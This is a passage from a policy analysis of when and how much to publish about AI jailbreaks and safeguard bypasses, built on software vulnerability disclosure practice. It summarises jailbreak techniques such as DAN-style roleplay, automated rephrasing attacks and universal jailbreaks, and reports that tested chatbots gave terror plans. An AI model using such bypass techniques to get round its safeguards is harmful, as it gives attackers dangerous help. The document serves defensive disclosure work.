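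If the account is right, the published wording had stopped working, but the general techniques behind such prompts had not. This makes sense, because developers can read the same papers as everyone else and train their models to refuse the printed examples. For example, developers trained their models to refuse a widely shared prompt called "DAN", but roleplay, the technique it relied on, persisted. Attackers can also automate the search for new wording, and those who do have little need for anyone else's. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* describes attacks in which two or more AI systems keep rephrasing a harmful request until some version gets past the safeguards.

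The failed prompts don't show how quickly prompts stop working, though. Brinsa doesn't give their dates, so they may have been a month old or three years old. Some may have failed because they were written for different models or different requests. To measure that speed, a tester would have to run the same prompts against the same services at regular intervals after publication. The four services also belong to large companies that update them often, but an old prompt that worked on an open-weight model will still work on an unmodified copy of it.

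The test has other limits as evidence about attackers. GAO ran it only once on each platform, so the results could be typical or lucky. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI, but they were professionals who could consult experts, and they may have been more patient than most criminals. GAO had no comparison group using only search engines, so its figure of weeks or months is an estimate rather than a measured difference. Google told GAO that the test had used earlier models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, according to Mascaro. All four companies say they have improved their products since.

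The failure rate per message can be tiny even when the person sending the messages gets everything they want. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three, or under 1%, fell short of its current policies, Brinsa reports. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directed the work at GAO, recalled one company saying that of more than 300 prompts, a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third a redirection to something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO had still obtained the information it was after. Estimates of a publication's effect should therefore count people or projects rather than messages.

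### Whether attackers copy what they read

There is very little direct evidence on how often criminals or extremists reuse published jailbreaks. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. These cases show that violent people use these tools, but not whether they had to bypass safeguards or, if so, where they learned how.

Cases published by AI companies suggest that many offenders don't need to copy a prompt. They often posed as security professionals, split up their tasks or bought access through resellers, all of which a person can think of without reading a research paper. But companies choose which cases to publish, and transcripts seldom show where a user got an idea, so an offender who learned to split up tasks from a misuse report would look the same as one who thought of it independently.

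Developers could measure copying much better than outsiders can. They could search the prompts of banned accounts for the wording of published jailbreaks and compare the number of matches in the weeks before and after each publication. A jump in matches would be good evidence of copying at level 5. Copying of a general technique would be harder to detect, but developers could still look for a rise in its use.

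There is better evidence on whether a bypass found on one model would work on others. NIST helped to analyse a competition, held with Gray Swan, in which participants attacked AI models. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A bypass that worked on a model with strong safeguards may therefore be one of the more dangerous to publish, even after that model's developer has fixed it, because it probably still works on products whose developers are slower to respond. The timing of publication should depend on when the last important model gets a fix.

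### A rough calculation

An author can combine these factors in a simple estimate:

Extra successful attempts = attempts per day × share of attackers who lacked the detail × success rate × days until fixed

An attempt here is one person's whole effort to get the forbidden help, however many messages it takes. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed among people who have read the detail. If some of them would have succeeded without it, the author should count only the increase in the success rate that comes from reading it.

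The numbers below are invented. Suppose that 20 people a day try to get help with some crime. In one case, the report describes a technique that most of them already know, and it works on a hosted model that the developer fixes within three days. In the other, the technique is new to most of them and works on open-weight models.

| | Known technique, hosted model | New technique, open-weight models |
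|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 20 | 20 |
| Share who lacked the detail | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Success rate | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Days until fixed | 3 | 180 |
| Extra successful attempts | 0.3 | 1,440 |

The second publication causes 4,800 times as many successes as the first. The wait for a fix is 60 times as long, the share of attackers who learn something is 16 times as large, and the success rate is 5 times as high. Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, so the result depends most on the number that varies most from case to case, which here is the time until the fix.

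For open-weight models, "days until fixed" can't be taken literally, because nobody can fix the copies already in circulation. The 180 days could instead stand for the time until attackers would have discovered the technique without the publication. If they would never have discovered it, the total keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

The number of attempts is also less stable than it appears in the table. Publicity may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, especially if the report names a product that is currently vulnerable. An author who expects wide press coverage should try a higher number.

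### Adding severity and prevented attacks

A count of successes gives a fake sign-in page the same weight as a biological weapon. The author can account for severity by multiplying the count by the average harm from one success, allowing for the many people who get a plan but never carry it out. Suppose that help with a phishing message counts as 1 unit of harm and help with a weapon of mass casualties counts as 1,000,000. If the known technique unlocks weapons help, its 0.3 successes come to 300,000 units. If the new technique unlocks only phishing help, its 1,440 successes come to 1,440 units. The known technique, which looked negligible by count, is then about 200 times as harmful as the new one. When the possible harm is that large, severity matters more than the time until a fix, and it is also the hardest number to estimate.

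The attackers' gain has to be weighed against the harm that publication prevents. This is easy for the known technique if it unlocks only ordinary fraud. Attackers would be expected to gain 0.3 extra successes, so the report is worthwhile if it helps another company stop even one similar fraud. The new technique is harder to judge, and the level of detail can change the answer. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of disclosure instead of asking only whether to publish.

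Suppose the new technique unlocks only phishing, and some offenders already use it on other companies' hosted services, where they succeed five times a day. A misuse report would help those companies stop some of this phishing for 60 days, until the offenders changed their behaviour. More detail helps the companies stop more, but it also raises the success rate of new attackers on open-weight models. The other numbers are still 20 attempts a day, a share of 0.8 and 180 days.

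| What the author prints | New attackers' success rate | Extra successes | Share the companies stop | Successes prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of technique (level 2) | 2% | 58 | 20% | 60 | 2 fewer |
| Pattern and signs (level 3) | 5% | 144 | 80% | 240 | 96 fewer |
| Reproducible method (level 4) | 50% | 1,440 | 90% | 270 | 1,170 more |

With these numbers, the author should publish the signs and withhold the method, because going from level 3 to level 4 prevents 30 more successes but causes 1,296 more. The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that defenders get most of what they need from the signs, and attackers from the steps. This is plausible when other developers could build a detector from a description, but an author should check it for each bypass.

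The result for level 3 is fragile. If readers of the signs succeeded 9% of the time instead of 5%, publication would cause about 259 extra successes and do slightly more harm than good. It would also do more harm than good if offenders recognised their own habits in the report and changed them within 30 days, because the companies would then prevent only 120 successes. Nobody can predict the success rate or the speed of offenders' response very precisely. The case against level 4 is much stronger. Even if the companies stopped every existing success for the full 60 days, they would prevent only 300, far fewer than the 1,440 that the method would add.

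It is therefore worth running the estimate with a low and a high value for each uncertain number. If the answer stays the same, the exact values don't matter. If it changes, the author knows which fact to find out, and can often do so by asking the developers of other affected models how soon they expect to have a fix. Authors can't do much about how many attackers there are or how much they already know, but they can lower the attackers' success rate by printing less and shorten the period of exposure by waiting to publish until developers have fixed the models that can be fixed.

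## Timing publication against the fix: what software vulnerability disclosure teaches

People who find flaws in software have argued since the late 1980s about when to publish them, and many now follow written rules that set a deadline in days. AI companies and testers have not agreed on a deadline for publishing ways to bypass safeguards. The software rules may not all suit AI, because each was a response to a particular problem and some of those problems look very different there.

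### From secrecy to deadlines

The oldest approach is to keep flaws secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) concedes that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, because attackers have to work out the design first. Problems arise when secrecy is the main defence. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble even if the enemy stole it, and according to Hall and colleagues, decades of experience support him. Designers who rely on secrecy feel safer than they are, and their systems tend to be weaker because outsiders can't examine them.

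In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers began sharing flaws openly through online magazines and public email lists such as Bugtraq. Publishing everything at once is called full disclosure. The best argument for it is that an attacker may already have found the flaw. Users who know about it can switch off the affected program, and publicity forces a response from vendors who might ignore a private letter. The drawback is that every attacker on the list learns of the flaw on the same day as the vendor.

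Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after a delay. Defenders get a head start, but the vendor can't hide the flaw indefinitely. In one version, the vendor chooses the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade before the company set up Project Zero, its team for finding flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) described the results as not particularly compelling, because many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed.

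CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has taken in reports and brokered fixes between vendors since 1988, had set a deadline much earlier. In October 2000, it told readers of Bugtraq that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). One critic, Paller, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he also thought CERT/CC would be blamed whatever it did.

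CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is still in force. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Before publication, it tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are safe. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it doesn't set a deadline for publication.

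Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the technical details. From 2021, if the vendor released a patch within that time, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it before publishing. Vendors had only seven days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero had no comparison group for these figures, and it acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying other fixes.

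Two of Project Zero's practices matter for the comparison with AI. When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details immediately, because it then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. The team also publishes proof-of-concept code, a small program showing that the flaw is real. It defends this by arguing that the code usually covers only one of the flaws an attacker must chain together, and that turning it into a real attack takes substantial further work.

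In July 2025 the team began announcing flaws before they were fixed, publishing the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline within about a week of a report. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often sits for a long time with the company that wrote it before reaching companies that build on its product, such as a phone maker using someone else's chip drivers. An early notice prompts those companies to ask about the fix. It contains no technical details, and Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On the five-level scale, it is level 1 plus a date. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objected that Google benefits whenever it lowers confidence in a competitor's product, although half of the flaws listed at the time were in Google's own products.

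### What publication does to attacks and fixes

The most dramatic figures on publication come from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), which used antivirus records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million real computers. Bilge and Dumitras took flaws that were already public, gathered the fingerprints of malicious files that exploited each one, and searched the computers' download histories for those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack, meaning one that exploits an undisclosed flaw.

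"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, including 11 not previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these results. Ten months of secrecy did not protect the first victims, who were mostly a few chosen targets, but attacks grew much more widespread after publication. It's unclear how much of that rise publication caused. Vendors often released a patch on the day of disclosure or soon after, so attackers could learn from the patch as well as from the advisory. Some of the attacks might have spread anyway, and Bilge and Dumitras had no similar group of flaws that stayed secret to compare. Their sample includes only flaws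 that attackers already knew how to exploit, so it is a poor guide to a flaw known only to a researcher. It is a closer match for a misuse report, where a few people are already using a bypass and many more might start.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* that publishing a vulnerability draws attackers and also makes vendors release patches sooner. The second conclusion is less secure. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, replotted records that Arora and other colleagues had compiled for 2001 to 2003, and the raw curve seems to contradict it. But the raw curve can mislead, because researchers may be quicker to go public about slow vendors, which would make publicity look as if it delayed the fix.

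A deadline can affect the quality of a patch as well as its speed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a model in which a public body influences both by choosing how long to protect the vendor from publication. A rushed vendor may block one way of exploiting the flaw and miss another.

Waiting to publish is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In 2017, RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-day flaws and exploits and estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still uses this estimate as a baseline. At a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo would be only about 1.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because they miss outsiders who find a flaw and keep quiet about it. The estimate also predates AI systems that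 can search for flaws.

### How AI shortened the deadlines

By 2026 rediscovery no longer looked rare. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, report that several researchers tend to send them the same AI-found flaw at once, often on the same day (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Nobody has published a new annual rate to replace the 5.7%. For illustration, if the rate were 5.7% a month, the chance of rediscovery would be about 16% over 90 days and 6% over 30.

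AI has also made it easier to find a flaw from the patch that repairs it. Lbath and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write web browser exploits within hours. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

Sometimes even less information is enough to build an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly 3,000 trials on 100 real web flaws, in which the models had different amounts of public information. The models exploited some of the flaws even with minimal disclosure. Missing context,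 such as the layout of the site's files, caused 86.4% of the failures, and a determined attacker could look up or work out that context.

These results weaken the reasoning behind early notices. Project Zero had argued that announcing a flaw in a named component gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. That was plausible when someone had to spend weeks looking for the flaw, but a hint is more useful to an attacker who can have agents search overnight. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports on 3 November 2026.

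There is much less evidence that real attackers have become faster. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time to fix or the time to attack. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and gives vendors 120 days to repair them, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median gap between a flaw's public record and its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws stayed between two and five days from 2022 on.

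Figures from the security company Mandiant are more alarming. In 2018 and 2019, attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch to start using the flaw. By 2023 the average was 5 days, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is minus 7, meaning attacks began a week before the patch. Most of that fall came before AI was finding flaws in real software. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before the patch can also pull the average below zero while the typical case hardly changes. Lbath and colleagues think that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or that defenders may be keeping up, but it's impossible to tell which from the records.

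Major organisations shortened their deadlines anyway. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish after a fixed number of days, with few exceptions. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days for installing patches, because attackers can now work out the details of a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic made similar cuts for flaws it finds in other people's software (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

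| Policy | Days from report to publication | Wait for technical details after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | No separate wait |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 for severe flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

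Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet a deadline they couldn't meet. The two organisations also disagree about whether vendors should get less time to fix severe flaws. Anthropic gives them less time, but Silvanovich argues that severity is a bad basis for the decision because it affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw, not how likely they are to find it.

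Both changed the publication date but not the amount of technical detail, which the Linux maintainers did change. Someone who finds a kernel flaw with AI now sends the fix and a description through the public process immediately, since an embargo would protect nobody. But they send the reproducer (the code that triggers the flaw) privately to the maintainers and leave exploit details out of the public message. This is the most useful precedent for misuse reports because it sets different publication dates for different levels of detail.

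### Where bypasses differ from software flaws

A software patch changes specific lines of code. Some patches fail, and Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left part of the flaw in place. Fixes for AI safeguard bypasses are usually partial, as with the "DAN" prompt. A bypass may also return when the company replaces the model, because training a new one can undo the earlier fix.

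Even Project Zero has trouble deciding whether a flaw is fixed. The team often had to write to a vendor several times before they agreed, and its new publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. Someone writing a misuse report can't ignore that question, because publishing a bypass that still works does far more harm than publishing one that doesn't. A reasonable test is to try the original bypass again on the current model, along with new wordings and other harmful requests. If several attempts succeed, the developer has only blocked one example, and the underlying problem remains.

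Proof-of-concept code for one link in an exploit chain leaves an attacker with weeks of skilled work, but someone can paste a working jailbreak into a chatbot and get the forbidden help in minutes. The usual defence of publishing such code therefore doesn't apply to prompts. Publishing a prompt is closer to publishing a complete exploit, which Project Zero accepts that attackers may quickly repurpose.

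The owner of a vulnerable computer can respond to a warning by installing the patch or unplugging the machine, which is why software organisations publish sooner when an attack is under way. But the victims of a fraud planned with a chatbot don't operate the chatbot, and knowing how the fraudster got past its safeguards wouldn't protect them. Most misuse reports from AI companies concern people who were already using a bypass, so applying the seven-day rule would mean publishing nearly all of them within a week. Active use of a bypass is a reason to tell the developers within days, but not to publish the method.

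The same bypass may work on several companies' models, and each company then has to fix its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If the first company to fix such a jailbreak publishes it before the others have fixed it, their models are exposed.

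Software has had similar cases, such as Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected many manufacturers at once. Google extended the deadline for them to 216 days. CERT/CC handles shared flaws by telling many vendors early. Project Zero generally refuses to pass its reports to third parties because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC's approach suits safeguard bypasses better because developers can't start fixing a problem they haven't heard about, but the risk of leaks is a good reason to keep the embargo short.

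Software disclosure practice fits open-weight models worst. The closest software equivalent is an old device that no longer receives updates. Publishing a flaw in such a device can still do some good, since the owner can replace it or take it off the network. With an open-weight model, the person running the vulnerable copy may be the attacker, who won't want to replace it. Under Project Zero's practice of publishing flaws that a vendor won't fix, an author would publish the whole method as soon as the developer explained that no fix was possible. That would give attackers a permanent tool and do very little good. Companies that host open-weight models for others can add their own classifiers, but a private report is enough for them to start.

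Bypasses are easier to handle than software flaws in one respect. A software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and users may take months to install it. When a developer changes a classifier on its own servers, an outsider learns only that certain prompts have stopped working, and every user gets the change at once, so there is no reason to add 30 days for installation. The author can publish as soon as the repair has passed a few tests, provided that no other important model has the same weakness.

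### Whether developers can fix bypasses quickly

The right deadline also depends on how long a repair takes, and Google and Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree about that. By their account, Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak, and that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

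They may be talking about different repairs. A developer can update a classifier quickly, but teaching the model to recognise a harmful purpose behind innocent requests is a research problem. Google is probably right that a short deadline won't produce the second kind of repair. That doesn't justify having no deadline, since a classifier that stops most attempts this month is worth having while the research continues. Similarly, a software vendor can disable a vulnerable feature while it works on a proper patch.

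Neither side offers figures on how long repairs take, and both have something at stake. Google would have to meet any deadline that became standard, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests developers' safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a central body publish how long fixes take for each model, which would do much to settle the question.

Until someone collects those figures, the history of software gives the optimists some support. Vendors took more than six months over many fixes when they could choose the date, yet they met Project Zero's deadline in over 95% of cases, so at least part of the earlier delay came from their priorities. How finders submit reports may also matter. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, software maintainers had fixed between 58% and 94% of the flaws that finders selected carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The programmes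 also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a tester who finds two hundred jailbreaks would do well to group them by technique before starting the countdown to publication.

### When to print each level

For hosted models, 30 days between the private report and publication is a sensible starting point. Project Zero and Anthropic are both moving toward that period, and an AI developer doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix. If several companies are affected and are making progress, the author could extend the period to 90 days. A longer embargo is hard to defend when others are likely to find the same bypass using AI.

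When its deadline passes, Project Zero releases the full technical details of a software vulnerability even if the vendor has no fix. For a safeguard bypass, the author should instead name the company and say that it has had the report for 30 days without fixing the problem. This puts the company under pressure while giving attackers much less than full publication would. Nobody has tested whether it would work as well as the threat of full publication, and naming a vulnerable product will attract some people to it. But full publication would put pressure on the company by helping people misuse its product.

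| Level | What the author can print at once | What waits for a fix | What to do if no fix is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Occurrence | That a bypass happened and what harm resulted | The name of a product that is still vulnerable, until the fix or the 30-day deadline | Name the product at the deadline |
| 2. Class of technique | A class that is already well known | A new class, until the main hosted models have a fix or 90 days have passed | Print the class after 90 days |
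| 3. Pattern and signs | Nothing yet; send the signs privately to other developers | Printing waits about 30 days for those developers to search their records, not for a fix | Print the signs, unless a reader could repeat the bypass from them |
| 4. Reproducible method | Nothing | The whole method, until the fix holds against variants on every important model | Withhold it indefinitely |
| 5. Working material | Nothing | The same test as for level 4, and a reader who needs the exact wording | Withhold it indefinitely |

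The dates for level 2 are a compromise. Publishing a new class of technique helps skilled attackers, and AI agents may turn a short description into a working bypass more easily than people could. But developers training the next generation of models need to know about the class, and after three months other people have probably found it. A widely known class needs no embargo, although attackers can learn where to try it if a report names a product that is still vulnerable.

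Level 3 has a different timetable because the signs help investigators find offenders rather than repair a model. Offenders can change their habits once the signs are published, so other developers should get to search their records first. A month is a guess at how long they need. If the bypass can't be fixed, the signs become more valuable, because catching the people who use it is then the main defence left.

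Levels 4 and 5 will often stay unpublished. An author who finds that a method also works on a widely used open-weight model should expect never to publish it. The same applies if the developer can block individual wordings but not the technique.

Suppose that on 1 March an auditor finds a new class of bypass that makes three companies' hosted models and one open-weight model help with fraud. She sends the details to all the developers that day. A week later she publishes a short notice that such a bypass exists, without naming the products. By 31 March two of the companies have fixed it and the third hasn't replied, so she publicly names that company and the date she reported the bypass. The company deploys a classifier on 20 April, and she spends a few days checking that new wordings fail too. She then publishes the class of technique and the signs it leaves in account records. She doesn't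 publish the steps or the prompts, because they still work on the open-weight model.

These dates are meant for ordinary crime. When a technique could get an AI to help with a weapon capable of killing thousands of people, one attacker's success could outweigh all the benefits of publication, and even the 90-day limit for a new class of technique may be too short.

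## Sending the full detail to those who can act on it

An author who decides not to publish a method can still send it privately to the people who can fix the model or search its records. Software security teams have done this for decades and use standard labels to show who may read what. The private channels for reporting AI bypasses are newer, and some of them don't work.

### Labelling a finding for different readers

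Security teams mark sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share it. A British government body created the protocol in 1999, according to SecurityWeek, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, issued the current version in August 2022. The table lists the labels with their definitions from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* and our suggestions for applying them to information about a bypass.

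| Label | Who may see the information | Suggested use for a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Anyone | The public summary: what happened, what harm resulted and, if it is well known, the class of technique (levels 1 and 2) |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Signs of the conduct, for misuse teams at other developers (level 3) |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Addresses and other indicators, for security companies that protect many customers |
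| AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation only | The method and prompts, for the developer of an affected model (levels 4 and 5) |
| RED | The individual recipients only | Facts that could expose a victim or a police investigation |

RED would often be the wrong label for a working jailbreak, because the person who opens the message couldn't show it to the engineer who maintains the classifier. GREEN can let the report spread too widely, because recipients should assume that the "community" means everyone who works in cybersecurity unless the sender defines it. A sender who wants only the misuse teams at AI companies to read the report has to say so in writing.

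The labels depend on trust. FIRST doesn't intend them as a formal classification scheme, and they don't cover encryption or licensing. A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows must ask the sender first, and the sender must make sure recipients understand the rules. Many AI researchers have never worked in incident response, so it's safer to state the restriction in a sentence next to the label.

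The auditor from the earlier example, who found a new class of bypass affecting several companies' models, would write three documents. The full file would go to each affected developer and contain the prompts, the dates and the exact product she tested. The product is easy to get wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need the model's version and whether the tester used the website, the programming interface or another company's product, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. A restricted annex, describing the signs that the bypass leaves in account records, would go to misuse teams at other developers. The public summary would leave out both the steps and the signs until the dates she has set for releasing them.

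Even in the full file, the auditor can blank out the dangerous parts of the model's answer. If the bypass produced instructions for a weapon, for example, the developer can run the prompt and see the full answer for itself.

### Where an outside researcher can report a bypass

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

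In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding safety problems such as ways to hijack another person's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private campaigns. One campaign, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The GPT-5.5 terms applied the NDA to all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant could not announce that she had succeeded.

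Anthropic has a similar programme for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company asked researchers to break classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule that stops participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

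Anthropic's terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks are much more open. When it relaunched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks for that model through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

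Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show it could handle such reports. If the company answered that biological information is more dangerous to circulate, that would be a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it wouldn't explain why a researcher can't say that a jailbreak existed.

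Researchers who don't fit either programme can email Anthropic. In the May 2026 version of its main bounty policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but asks people who find them to write to a dedicated address with enough detail to replicate the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook this address when they argue that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. They may still be right that such a researcher can't report one safely. Anthropic promises in the policy to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but those promises are about software vulnerabilities. A researcher who had broken the usage rules to test a jailbreak couldn't be sure that they covered her.

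Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) also exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting options that Google offers instead. One let them give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gave them no receipt or way to follow the report. The other was a form for reporting illegal content, and Google warned that it might not act on reports. Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak method, which a developer needs to know to block the next variant.

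SpaceXAI directs people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after their survey to replace this collection of forms with a single one. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The user then fills in at least six fields. The tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should get it, but doesn't keep a copy.

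One possible recipient is the coordination centre CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report enters the platform that CERT/CC already uses for software flaws, and specialists review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. This coordination matters most for a jailbreak that works on many models, because a single company has little reason to check its competitors' products.

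But FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out on 1 July 2026. It could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Anyone using it should therefore check that each recipient has the report. It is still useful for preparing a report, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

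### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could cause serious harm, but they object to agreements that cover everything and never expire. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder stays quiet only temporarily and can still warn other affected companies. Under the bounty terms, a researcher may have to stay quiet even after the fix, and it's unclear whether she can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

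The companies say little about why they want so much secrecy. OpenAI gave no reason for its NDA in its July announcement. In its main policy, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. Anthropic's severity scale suggests a more specific reason, since it rates a jailbreak as less serious while the finder keeps it confidential.

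There are other plausible reasons. A winning entry in a biology bounty contains the dangerous answers as well as the prompt. A bounty may also test safeguards before release, when an early account could help attackers prepare. Companies may also worry about being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They suspect that this fear also leads some companies to ignore unsolicited reports.

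These reasons justify secrecy for different lengths of time. Dangerous answers should stay secret permanently, and so should prompts whose variants still work. The case for secrecy about an unreleased safeguard weakens once the company has released it and fixed the flaw. None of the public-safety reasons justifies stopping a researcher from saying, a year after the repair, that she found a universal jailbreak in a named model and that the company took five weeks to fix it.

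Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar rule. They would let an NDA cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Exceptions would let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

On the five-level scale, full prompts are level 5 and a high-level description is roughly level 2. The proposal doesn't clearly cover the levels in between. A researcher could explain every step in her own words without quoting a prompt, and an agreement that mentioned only prompts and outputs might allow it. The agreement should therefore also restrict reproducible methods, and it should set a date for releasing the signs of the conduct so that they don't stay confidential along with the method.

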